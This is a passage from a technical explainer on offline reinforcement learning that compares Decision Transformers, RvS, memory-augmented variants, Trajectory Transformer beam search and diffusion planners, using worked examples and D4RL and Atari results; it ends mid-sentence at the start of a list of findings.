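$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\big(a_t - \pi_\theta(\hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t})\big)^2.$$

For discrete actions such as joystick movements, the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this didn't improve performance. Without the return tokens, the method would be behaviour cloning conditioned on a short history of states and actions, and it has some of the same problems. For example, if the operator's left and right routes around an obstacle earned the same return, the squared-error loss used for continuous actions still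 pushes the model towards the average of the two, because both routes have the same return label.

A later paper, *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argues that the model needs only the latest return-to-go. Successive returns-to-go differ by one reward, so the earlier ones add only information about past rewards, which the paper argues is irrelevant to the next action under standard assumptions. Its redesign removes the return tokens and uses the latest return to rescale and shift the transformer's output just before the action prediction. The average score over nine D4RL datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, though nearly half of the gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium.

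The paper attributes the improvement to removing redundant inputs, but in its own control experiment, hiding the older returns from an otherwise unchanged Decision Transformer raised the average by only 0.4 points. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from how the return enters the network, which fits what both groups had found in 2019 about commands applied by multiplication. The basic recipe is still in use, for example as the starting point for *Decision Titan* (2026), a design with a longer memory.

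### Acting with a target return

At the start of an episode no rewards have arrived, so there is no return-to-go to compute. The user supplies one, the target return, and the following loop does the rest:

1. Give the model the target return and the first state.
2. Carry out the action that it predicts.
3. Observe the reward and the next state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target, and append the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence.
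5. Predict the next action from the latest $K$ steps, and repeat until the episode ends.

If the initial target is 3 and the rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the model receives targets of 3, 2 and 2, as in the training example, and the target after the last reward is 0. Subtracting each reward from the target matches training, where each return-to-go equals the previous one minus a reward. Srivastava and colleagues had already used the same loop, along with a countdown of the remaining time.

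When rewards fall short, the target becomes harder to reach. If the first reward is 0 instead of 1, the target stays at 3, with one fewer step in which to earn it. The robot arm receives its only reward at the end, so its target remains 1 throughout, even after the cup has rolled off the table. If the logs contain no example of the arm recovering a cup from the floor, the model was never trained on this state together with this return, and its prediction is a guess. Negative rewards raise the target, so a penalty of 5 turns a target of 100 into 105. Srivastava and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated moon landing and capped the target at an estimate of the highest possible return.

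Nothing in the loop checks whether the target return is achievable. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the returns achieved matched different targets, but the user still had to choose the target.

### What the method leaves out

Unlike the value-based methods, a Decision Transformer has no value function and does not use bootstrapping, which is one part of the deadly triad. Its training target is always a recorded action, as in behaviour cloning, so the feedback that drove value estimates above 900 in the humanoid maze cannot arise.

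A Decision Transformer doesn't discount rewards either. Discounting helps keep bootstrapped values finite and stable, but it also changes the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size, and Schmidhuber objected that discount factors distort the real rewards. Without discounting, a cup placed on the shelf at step 500 adds as much to the return-to-go as one placed at step 5, so a user who prefers the faster attempt has to put that preference into the reward.

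Unlike CQL and TD3+BC, the Decision Transformer has no explicit penalty for unusual actions. Chen and colleagues conjecture that value-based methods need such pessimism because they optimise a policy against a learned function, and this optimisation exploits the function's errors. The Decision Transformer never uses a learned function as an objective, so it would not need the penalty.

This explanation of why training is stable is reasonable and fits what is known about overestimation, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it with an experiment that isolates the cause. A simpler reason the Decision Transformer has no separate penalty for straying from the data is that its entire loss is the squared distance from the recorded action, which is what TD3+BC adds as a penalty. This protects the policy only for combinations of state and return like those in the logs. A high target return can still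 take the model outside them, and no penalty then keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method by finding the shortest path through a graph, with only random walks as training data. The reward is −1 for each step until the walker reaches the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining.

In a simple example, the logs contain two walks to a goal G, with a reward of −1 per step. The first goes A, B, C, D, G, with returns-to-go of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The second goes E, B, G, with returns-to-go of −2, −1 and 0. The shortest route from A is A, B, G, which neither walk followed. If the user asks for a return of −2 from A, the logs contain no matching example, but the model will probably go to B because the only recorded walk from A did. Subtracting the reward of −1 leaves a target of −1, which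 matches the second walk at B, so the model goes straight to G. If the user had asked for −4, the target at B would have been −3, and the model would have gone through C and D.

The user therefore has to know in advance that two steps are enough. For this illustration, Chen and colleagues removed that requirement by training the model to predict returns as well as actions. At each node, the model generated its own target return from its predicted distribution of returns multiplied by a prior that favours short paths. At B, it could then choose a target of −1 over −3, whatever target it had used at A.

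Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each through a random graph of 20 nodes. The paths it generated were nearly as short as the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them did not appear as part of any training walk. So the model did more than retrieve its best examples, although retrieval would have been enough in most cases. The graph is an easy case, since it has only 20 states and moves have no random outcomes. Chen and colleagues did not use the prior in their other experiments, where they set the target return themselves and changed it only by subtracting the rewards received.

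### The 2021 experiments

The main comparison used the three D4RL running tasks, with medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for each. The Decision Transformer was small for a transformer, with three layers and one attention head. It scored an average of 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. Chen and colleagues also collected data for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. With Reacher included, the averages fell to 69.2 for the Decision Transformer and 54.2 for CQL.

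About two-thirds of Decision Transformer's lead over CQL came from the medium-replay data, where it averaged 62.0 and CQL averaged 40.5. On the medium data they were almost equal, at 61.4 and 60.5. However, the CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets. When *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) compared the methods on the same version, CQL scored slightly higher.

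For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 1% of the replay data, or 500,000 steps, from each of four games. They also ran an unusually demanding check on their own method. If a return-conditioned policy works by imitating the trajectories that match a high target, then cloning only the best trajectories might do just as well. They ranked the data by return and cloned the best 10%, 25% and 40%, as well as all of it. A score of 100 represents a skilled human player:

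| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer had the highest score on Breakout, but its three training runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 97.5, so its lead over CQL is uncertain. On Qbert, it scored far below CQL and no better than behavior cloning. On Pong, the Decision Transformer and CQL scored similarly. On Seaquest, every method scored so far below human play that their ranking is not very informative.

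Cloning the best 10% of the data failed on Atari because it left only about 50,000 steps to learn from. The Decision Transformer trains on all of the data and uses the return label to separate good play from bad, so it can also learn what the game looks like from poor trajectories.

The check gave a very different result on D4RL, where data are plentiful. Across the medium and medium-replay datasets, now including Reacher, cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, within two points of the Decision Transformer, while cloning all of it averaged 39.5. Filtering the data and then using ordinary imitation therefore achieved most of what return conditioning did on these tasks. The Decision Transformer had one practical advantage because nobody had to decide in advance what fraction of the data to keep. On Hopper medium-replay, the clone scored 70.6 with the best 10% but only 31.0 with the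 best 40%, while the Decision Transformer scored 82.7.

One of two further experiments on late rewards used Key-to-Door, in which an agent moves from a room with a key, through an empty room, to a room with a door. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. CQL has to pass the value of the key back through every step in the empty room, while the Decision Transformer's return label links the first room directly to the reward. Behavior cloning on only the successful trajectories did about as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1%. With 1,000 trajectories, of which only about 30 would have been successes, the Decision Transformer reached 71.8% and behavior cloning 69.9%.

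Chen and colleagues also trained a version for this task that predicts the return throughout the episode. Its estimate of success changed when the agent picked up the key or left it behind, and its attention weights were concentrated on the key and the door. The model had learned which events mattered, although the training loss did not label them.

The other experiment took the Hopper datasets and moved all of the reward to the last step of each trajectory. On the medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer's score barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0. On the medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer's score fell from 82.7 to 78.5 and CQL's from 48.6 to 2.0. Srivastava and colleagues had seen the same contrast with online methods in 2019. They noted that delaying the reward also hides part of the state, because the final reward depends on earlier events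 that the current state may not show. A method that uses only the current state therefore has a further disadvantage, besides the difficulty of passing values back over many steps.

Delaying the reward makes no difference to filtered cloning, which needs only each trajectory's total reward. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) revisited the comparison between filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer on sparse-reward tasks from Robomimic and D4RL. Filtered cloning with a plain feed-forward network matched or beat the Decision Transformer.

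## What history and architecture contribute

A Decision Transformer differs from the simplest behaviour cloning in two ways. Its input includes the return that followed each action, and it uses a transformer to process the last $K$ steps instead of only the current state. Each change can be made without the other, since a cloned policy can use the history without returns, and a plain network can use the current state with a target return.

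### Removing one ingredient at a time

Chen and colleagues tried both on Atari. Their behaviour-cloning baseline used the same transformer and the same history as the Decision Transformer, but no returns. In a separate test they kept the returns and cut the context length from 30 steps (50 for Pong) to one:

| Game | Return and history | History only | Return only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
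| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

In all four games, the model did better when given the history but not the return than when given the return but not the history. The difference was very large on Pong but well within the variation between training runs on Qbert. The numbers are rough, with three runs per setting, but the history seems to have mattered at least as much as the return label the method is known for.

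The benefit of history on Atari is a little surprising, because each "state" is already a stack of recent screen images, which shows how fast and in what direction a ball is moving. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model work out which of the many policies in the data produced the actions.

### When the past is informative

One reason history can help is that the current observation may not reveal the full state. Suppose a robot arm's camera cannot see inside the closed gripper, but a force sensor detected a cup five steps ago. A policy that uses only the latest observation cannot distinguish a full gripper from an empty one. In theory, everything useful in the history can be summarized in a belief state, which is the probability of each possible true state given the observations and actions so far. If the current observation contains the full state, an optimal policy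 doesn't need the history.

The other reason is mixed data, and it applies even when the state is complete. Suppose the operator and the early control program each produced half of the arm's logs. The operator moves slowly on 90% of steps and the program on 20%, whatever the state. From the state alone, the best prediction is a slow move with probability 0.55. After three slow moves in a row, the probability that the operator is in control is

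$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.99,$$

and the predicted probability of another slow move rises to 0.89. The history has made the recorded action easier to predict, although it contains nothing about the cup. The return label can do part of the same job. If the program rarely succeeds, a target return of 1 already points to the operator.

Some of the benefit of a longer history may come during training. *CroSTAta* (2025) trained transformers to imitate demonstrations of robot manipulation, without using returns. Policies trained with one or three past steps did much worse than one trained with 15. But when the 15-step policy ran with a shorter history, its performance dropped only a little at inserting a peg and occasionally improved at stacking cubes. Chen and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility. Their one-step test can't rule it out because it shortened the context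 in both training and use.

### A plain network with a well-chosen condition

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, removed both history and attention. (The name stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning.) Their policy is a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is the current state joined to an outcome $\omega$, and training maximises

$$\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\omega \mid \tau_{t:H})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)\big],$$

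where $f$ picks an outcome from the rest of the same trajectory. In one version the outcome is the average reward over the remaining steps, and in the other it is a state that the trajectory reached later, which serves as a goal.

On the nine running datasets that Chen and colleagues used, the reward-conditioned version averages 71.7, three points below the Decision Transformer. If history helped mainly by identifying the policy behind the data, the gap should be widest where many policies contributed. The gap is widest on the medium-replay data, which came from many policies (4.6 points), but it is almost as wide on the medium data, which came from one (3.6). On the medium-expert data it is only 0.8, perhaps because the return already separates the two policies. The Atari and D4RL results are compatible, since the running tasks provide the full state and plenty of data. On data from random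 actions, both return-conditioned methods averaged less than 4, while CQL averaged 10.1.

The choice of outcome mattered far more than the missing history. In AntMaze, the network scored 53.5 when conditioned on the goal's location and 25.6 when conditioned on reward. The Decision Transformer scored 19.8, and cloning only the successful trajectories scored 41.4. In the simulated kitchen, the network scored 54.0 with goals but only 1.0 with rewards, far below the 51.5 that plain cloning scored with no condition. Emmons and colleagues speculate that a location helps the network generalise across space in a way that a single reward number doesn't. Conditioning on goals does require the extra knowledge of which state earns the reward.

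Their other main finding is that performance can depend on capacity, meaning how complicated a function the network can represent. Wider networks did better on Hopper medium-expert and on one of the kitchen datasets. A conditional policy needs this capacity because it has to represent the behaviour for every outcome, not just the best. This may explain why Kumar and colleagues got little benefit from return conditioning in 2019 and concluded that it needed help from advantages.

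Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, helped on the small set of human kitchen demonstrations but hurt on Hopper medium-expert and a medium-sized AntMaze. Error on held-out data was a poor guide to these choices. In the kitchen, settings with nearly identical held-out error produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Choosing well therefore requires running the candidates, as it does for the weight $\alpha$ in TD3+BC.

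### Replacing attention

*How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a policy needs a transformer to make use of history. It kept the returns, states and actions as inputs but replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. One task was to balance a pendulum on a motorised rotating arm, using expert data with an average return of 5.95. In simulation, the LSTM scored 5.93, a feedforward network trained by behaviour cloning scored 1.82, and the Decision Transformer scored 0.46. On the physical pendulum, the LSTM and the cloned network both matched the expert, and the Decision Transformer scored 0.38.

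The clone received only the current state as input, so a lack of history does not explain the transformer's failure on the real pendulum. Siebenborn and colleagues used the original code's default settings, and a better-tuned transformer might have worked. They also found that changing the target return had no visible effect on either sequence model. This is unsurprising for the balancing data, where returns hardly varied and so gave the network little information for predicting actions.

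*Decision ConvFormer* (2023) goes further and removes the dependence on content. In self-attention, the weight on an earlier token depends on what the tokens contain. The paper's experiments pointed to weights that concentrate on the recent past and can stay the same for every input, so it uses a fixed filter of length $L$:

$$z_i = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w_l\, x_{i-l}.$$

A convolution is a weighted sum of the last $L$ tokens, with weights that are fixed after training. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores of 82.2 for the convolution and 76.2 for the Decision Transformer on the nine running datasets. The difference is larger on Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated human-like hand handles a pen, a hammer and a door. The convolution averages 52.5 on these tasks and the Decision Transformer averages 32.2.

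*Decision Mamba* (2024) replaces attention with a state-space block, which updates a running summary after each token and learns what to keep. The block's computation grows linearly with sequence length, while attention's grows quadratically. However, the model still receives only the last $K$ steps, so the new block alone does not give it access to anything older.

### Assumptions in the token layout

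In the original layout, one token in three holds the return, a single number. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so $3K$ tokens require about $9K^2$ comparisons and $2K$ tokens require $4K^2$. Taking the return out of the sequence therefore removes more than half of the comparisons. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, which applies the latest return after the transformer, also found that attention then concentrated more on recent steps. On the tile game 2048, every version scored 0.93, with or without the change. The only reward there comes when the player completes a target tile, so the return-to-go stays constant until then and the older return tokens repeat the latest one.

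Wang and colleagues, largely the same team, compared injecting the return before the transformer, by merging it with the states, with injecting it afterward. Their scores on the running tasks are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they are not a second confirmation. The Adroit results are new. Their reported average of 53.1 uses the best variant for each dataset. The best single variant averages 48.3, still far above the Decision Transformer and a little below the convolution.

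The earlier argument that only the latest return matters also did not fully hold on Adroit. Rescaling and shifting the network's signals by the return worked well on the running tasks but failed on the hand tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rewards that jump after tiny changes in state. A jump in past rewards can indicate an important event, such as the hand gripping the hammer, that barely shows in the recorded states. Their best variants used the whole sequence of returns in the window. The earlier paper had already recommended adding past rewards to the observation when they carry such information.

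Decision Transformer learns a separate embedding for each time step. If the logs stop at step 1,000, training never adjusts the embeddings for later steps, so a robot arm that runs for longer gives the model inputs it has not learned to use. The embedding also makes the same arm position look different to the model at step 10 and step 500. This is useful if the task has a deadline, but otherwise the model has to generalise across time steps as well.

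### Memory beyond the window

The fixed context is the hardest of these assumptions to work around, because the model cannot use anything older than $K$ steps unless the current input still shows it. *Decision Titan* adds a memory that survives from one window to the next. It splits an episode into chunks and uses attention within each chunk. Alongside the attention layers it has a small network $M$ whose weights $\theta$ keep changing while the policy runs. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$ and a content vector $v_t$, and adjusts $M$ so that the key retrieves the content:

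$$m_t = \gamma_t m_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \lVert M(k_t;\theta_{t-1}) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad \theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{t-1} + m_t.$$

Here $\eta_t$ sets how strongly to write, $\alpha_t$ how much to forget, and $\gamma_t$ how long earlier updates continue to have an effect. A later query similar to $k_t$ retrieves something close to $v_t$. In practice, the updates happen in batches. Training has to use whole episodes in order, which is slower than sampling short windows.

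In the main test, the policy must memorise a list of up to ten digits, wait, and repeat it. Every demonstration is perfect, so the return label carries no information and the test isolates memory. With a context of five steps, Decision Titan learned to remember digits across waits of 100 steps, 20 times its context length. It made no mistakes when each digit came with a position label that reappeared at recall, but with only a signal to start repeating, it got more than half of the ten digits wrong. Random guessing would get nine wrong.

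The choice of time embedding strongly affected how well models trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps handled longer ones. A version whose step count restarted in every chunk stayed perfect up to 175 steps, but only two of its five training runs learned the task. Counting from the start of the episode generalised worst, because longer waits produced embeddings that were absent from training. All five runs learned the task with an embedding that combined both counts.

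The memory brought no benefit on the running tasks, where the current state is enough. *Decision Titan* acknowledges that another design, ELMUR, has handled corridors of a million steps in a simpler memory test. ELMUR overwrites only its least recently used memory slot, while every update in Decision Titan slightly changes everything in $M$.

### Past actions as false evidence

A longer history also contains more of the policy's own actions, and these can mislead it. The person or program that chose the actions in the logs may have used information that the logs don't contain, in which case the actions are evidence about that information. For example, if the operator could see a cup that was hidden from the arm's camera, reaching left suggests that the cup is on the left. When the model itself chooses to reach left, the action gives no evidence about where the cup is. But training a model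 only to predict the next item in a log doesn't teach it to treat the two cases differently, so it can take its own action as evidence that the cup is on the left. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

Their worked case is a row of five slot machines. One is the best and pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A sequence model learns from these records without being told the best machine, $\theta$. It starts by picking machine 3 at random, and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the demonstrator's, its belief that machine 3 is best becomes

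$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The belief began at 1/5, so losing has made the model *more* confident in the machine. The correct calculation leaves out the probability of the choice, because the model made it without knowing $\theta$:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{13}.$$

The first model plays machine 3 again with probability 0.27 and the second with probability 0.14. When the model's own choices counted as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three example runs of 20 rounds. With the correction, it increasingly played the best machine in all three runs.

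In the language of causal inference, the correction treats the model's own actions as interventions, written $\text{do}(a)$, and only the observations as evidence. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which was 0.6 or 0.1 in the first calculation, drops out and leaves

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

A neural network has no separate factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ to delete, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that produces the same effect. The learner chooses an action, which is added to its history. An expert who knows $\theta$ then reveals what they would have done, and the loss penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. This closely resembles DAgger and has the same drawback offline. Once the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the log has no record of what would have happened next. The learner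 also can't switch to another log that begins with its own action, because the best machine may be different there. More data of the same kind does not help, and Ortega and colleagues describe the offline case as an open problem.

A similar problem can arise when the model's implicit guess about which policy produced its past actions distorts what it does next. A paper by an alumnus of MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, calls this predictor-policy incoherence. In the earlier example of the slow operator and the fast program, suppose the model happens to start with one fast move. The probability that the operator is in control falls from 1/2 to 1/9, and the predicted probability of a slow move falls from 0.55 to 0.28, so the model then behaves mostly like the bad program. A high target return counteracts this only to the extent that the operator and the program earned different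 returns.

Self-delusion should be negligible when the observations reveal what the demonstrator knew, as they roughly do in the D4RL running tasks. A policy like the one in *RvS*, which doesn't take its past actions as input, largely avoids the problem but lacks the memory needed for partially observed tasks. Removing only the action tokens from the history may not be enough, because a robot arm's past joint angles still show fairly clearly which way it has been moving.

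## Planning with a model of whole trajectories

A trajectory planner predicts several possible futures, compares them and carries out the beginning of the best one, whereas a Decision Transformer chooses one action at a time without predicting where it will lead. Control engineers have long planned this way, using equations derived from physics. An offline learner has to learn its model from logged data instead, and a model that predicts well can still work poorly for planning.

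### Why optimisers exploit learned models

Classical trajectory optimisation searches for the actions $a_{0:H}$ that earn the highest total reward, using a dynamics model $f$ to predict each next state. In model predictive control, the controller carries out only the first action, observes the next state and solves the problem again from there. This limits the harm from small errors in $f$, because each new plan starts from an observed state instead of a predicted one.

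The owner of the robot arm doesn't know $f$, but could train a neural network $\hat f$ on the logs and plan with that. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, observe that this rarely works well, and that the plans often look "more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". (An adversarial example is an input, such as a slightly altered image, that somebody has searched for because a network gets it wrong.)

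The optimiser has access only to the predicted return, which is the true return plus an error:

$$\hat J(a_{0:H}) = J(a_{0:H}) + e(a_{0:H}).$$

The optimiser therefore favours plans that the model greatly overestimates as well as plans that are good. Suppose nobody ever ran the arm's motors at full power. The network's predictions for full power are guesses, and if it happens to predict that a full-power plan will put the cup on the shelf, the optimiser will choose that plan. Even with only 10 commands to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans, so there are plenty of errors to find. The maximum in Q-learning picks out overestimated actions for the same reason.

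Errors also build up along a plan, because the network's predicted state becomes its input for the next step. An error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

A planner can fail even with perfect dynamics. In Maze2D, a D4RL task in which a ball must reach a goal in a maze, Janner and colleagues report an average score of only 16.2 for a standard optimiser that used the true dynamics. The reward comes only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away, and a search that tries action sequences seldom reaches it.

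### Beam search with the Trajectory Transformer

Janner, Li and Levine (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, at about the same time as the Decision Transformer appeared. They trained a transformer to predict everything in a log, including the states and rewards.

The model works with discrete tokens, so it first sorts each number into a bin. If a state consists of $N$ numbers and an action of $M$, one time step becomes $N+M+1$ tokens, the last of which is the reward. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 motor commands, so each step takes 15 tokens, where a Decision Transformer uses three. The bins can have equal width or be quantiles, which hold equal numbers of recorded values. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, equal-width bins scored 40.8 and quantiles scored 95.0. Speeds vary widely in that dataset, and the equal-width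 bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements.

Training maximises the joint log-likelihood of each trajectory:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(s_t^i \mid s_t^{<i},\tau_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P_\theta(a_t^j \mid a_t^{<j},s_t,\tau_{<t}) + \log P_\theta(r_t \mid a_t,s_t,\tau_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$, and $s_t^{<i}$ is the components of the current state before component $i$. The first term serves as a dynamics model, the second as an imitation of the behaviour policy and the third as a reward model. For planning, the model also learns to predict the discounted return-to-go as one more token per step. It learns this from recorded returns, without bootstrapping.

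The Trajectory Transformer plans with beam search, a method for finding likely sentences with a language model. Beam search keeps the best $B$ partial sequences, extends each in several ways, and again keeps the best $B$. To plan for reward, the Trajectory Transformer ranks partial plans by the predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return afterwards.

In a small example with $B = 2$ and no discounting, the model first proposes three transitions, A, B and C. It then proposes two continuations for each plan that survives:

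| Plan | Rewards so far | Predicted return afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | **6** |
| C | 1 | 4 | **5** |
| B, D | 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 | **7** |
| B, E | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C, F | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | **8** |
| C, G | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first round drops A, even though it has the highest immediate reward. If the search stops after the second round, the planner takes the first action in the sequence C, F and then searches again from the state it reaches. Without the second round, it would have chosen B.

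The estimate for C rose from 5 to 8 during the search. The predicted return reflects what the behaviour policy usually went on to earn, so a search can find a continuation that is better than usual. It can also find one that the model overrates, and the score would be 8 in either case. Each proposed transition includes a next state as well as an action, so the search can also select lucky outcomes, which the next section discusses.

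The Trajectory Transformer limits the exploitation of model errors by sampling candidate actions from $P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \tau_{<t})$, which imitates the recorded behaviour. A classical optimiser treats the actions as free variables and can try anything. Suppose that the model gives a wild swing of the arm a probability of 1 in 1,000 and greatly overestimates its return. A classical optimiser will eventually find the swing, while a search that samples 100 actions will include it only about 10% of the time. Janner, Li and Levine argue that sampling from the imitated behaviour removes the need for explicit pessimism. The protection weakens as the number of samples grows, since 1,000 samples would include the swing 63% of the time.

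The model's predictions were unusually accurate for their time. On a simulated humanoid, its trajectories were still visually indistinguishable from real ones after 100 steps, whereas a well-tuned ensemble of ordinary one-step networks was accurate for no more than a few dozen. A version of the transformer that used only the latest step did about as well when the full state was visible, so most of the improvement came from the architecture and the token-by-token predictions, and little from the history. History mattered more when half of the state variables were randomly hidden.

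On the nine D4RL running datasets, the planner averaged 78.9, close to CQL's 77.6 and above the Decision Transformer's 74.7. In AntMaze, where most trajectories receive no reward, recorded returns gave the search too little guidance, so the paper replaced them with IQL's learned value function. The planner then averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for IQL's own policy and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer. The paper suggests this is because planning is less sensitive to errors in $Q$ than policy extraction is. But Park and colleagues later found that weighted cloning, the method IQL used to extract its policy, is weak, which may explain part of the gap.

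### Diffuser: generating all the steps together

Beam search builds a plan in time order, but the right first step often depends on where the plan has to end. Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) generates all the steps at once. It treats a trajectory as a table in which each column holds the state and action for one time step, much as an image is a grid of pixels.

Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$ and teaches a network to predict that noise:

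$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2.$$

The superscript $i$ is the noise level, not the time step. As $i$ rises, $\bar\alpha_i$ falls towards 0 and less of the original trajectory remains. To generate a plan, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each level. It computes a mean $\mu$ from the predicted noise, then samples a slightly cleaner trajectory around that mean with covariance $\Sigma^i$.

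Left alone, this process produces trajectories that resemble the data, good and bad alike. To get better ones, Diffuser trains a second network, $\hat J$, to predict the return of a partly noised trajectory, and moves each denoising step in the direction that raises the prediction:

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \lambda\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla \hat J(\mu),\; \Sigma^i\big).$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Because the gradient is multiplied by $\Sigma^i$, guidance changes the plan most while the plan is still noisy and the variance is large. With $\lambda = 1$ and a gradient of 2 for some joint angle, the shift is 0.5 when the variance is 0.25 but only 0.02 when the variance has fallen to 0.01.

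When the task is to reach a known goal, Diffuser does not need $\hat J$. After every denoising step, it overwrites the first state in the table with the current state and the last state with the goal. The model then fills in the rest of the table to fit these two states, as image-editing software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

In Maze2D, Diffuser averaged a score of 119.5, compared with 47.0 for IQL. When the goal changed at the start of every episode, Diffuser averaged 129.4 without retraining, while a version of IQL adapted to varying goals fell to 16.9. On the running tasks, where Diffuser relied on the return predictor, it averaged 77.5, about the same as CQL and IQL.

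In their most informative experiment, which the paper describes in only one sentence, Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside a classical optimiser, and it did no better than random actions. This is what would happen if the optimiser exploited the model's errors, since it could try actions that the model had never seen together with those states. The result isn't conclusive, though, because a model trained to generate whole trajectories may simply be poor at predicting the results of actions it didn't generate.

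### Decision Diffuser: steering with a return label

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, removed the separate return predictor. Their Decision Diffuser receives the trajectory's return $y$ as a label during training, much as a Decision Transformer does, except that in a quarter of the examples an empty label $\varnothing$ replaces it. The network therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without the label. When planning, it exaggerates the difference:

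$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_i,\varnothing,i) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_i,y,i) - \epsilon_\theta(x_i,\varnothing,i)\big].$$

If the prediction for one entry is 0.2 without the label and 0.5 with it, then $\omega = 1.6$ gives 0.68. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, always sets the target return to 1, and uses values of $\omega$ from 1.2 to 1.8. Decision Diffuser is both a planner and a return-conditioned policy, so the user still has to supply a target.

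The plan $x$ contains only states. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that connects the current state to the next planned one, as $a_t = g_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$. Ajay and colleagues left actions out of the plan because motor torques change abruptly from step to step and are hard to generate as a smooth sequence. In a simulated block-pushing task with torque control, planning only the states raised the success rate from 71.8% to 84.7%. When the actions were changes in the gripper's position, which vary smoothly, both versions succeeded about 87% of the time.

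Decision Diffuser reduces the randomness of each denoising step. On Hopper medium-expert, halving the variance gave a score of 111.8, compared with 107.1 at full variance and 104.3 with none. Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 over the nine running datasets.

### Which design choices matter

Later planners combined these ingredients in many ways, and it was hard to tell which ones helped. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out. Their best design, Diffusion Veteran, is simpler than most. It generates a batch of plans without guidance, scores each with a critic trained on recorded returns, keeps the best, and uses inverse dynamics to get the action.

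Sampling and selecting in this way did best overall, but steering with a return label did slightly better in the simulated kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because the maze data contain many near-optimal trajectories and the kitchen data contain few. Selection can only choose among the plans that the model generates. If one plan in 1,000 is excellent, a batch of 50 will contain an excellent plan only about 5% of the time, whereas a return label can make the model generate such plans more often.

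The other findings were:

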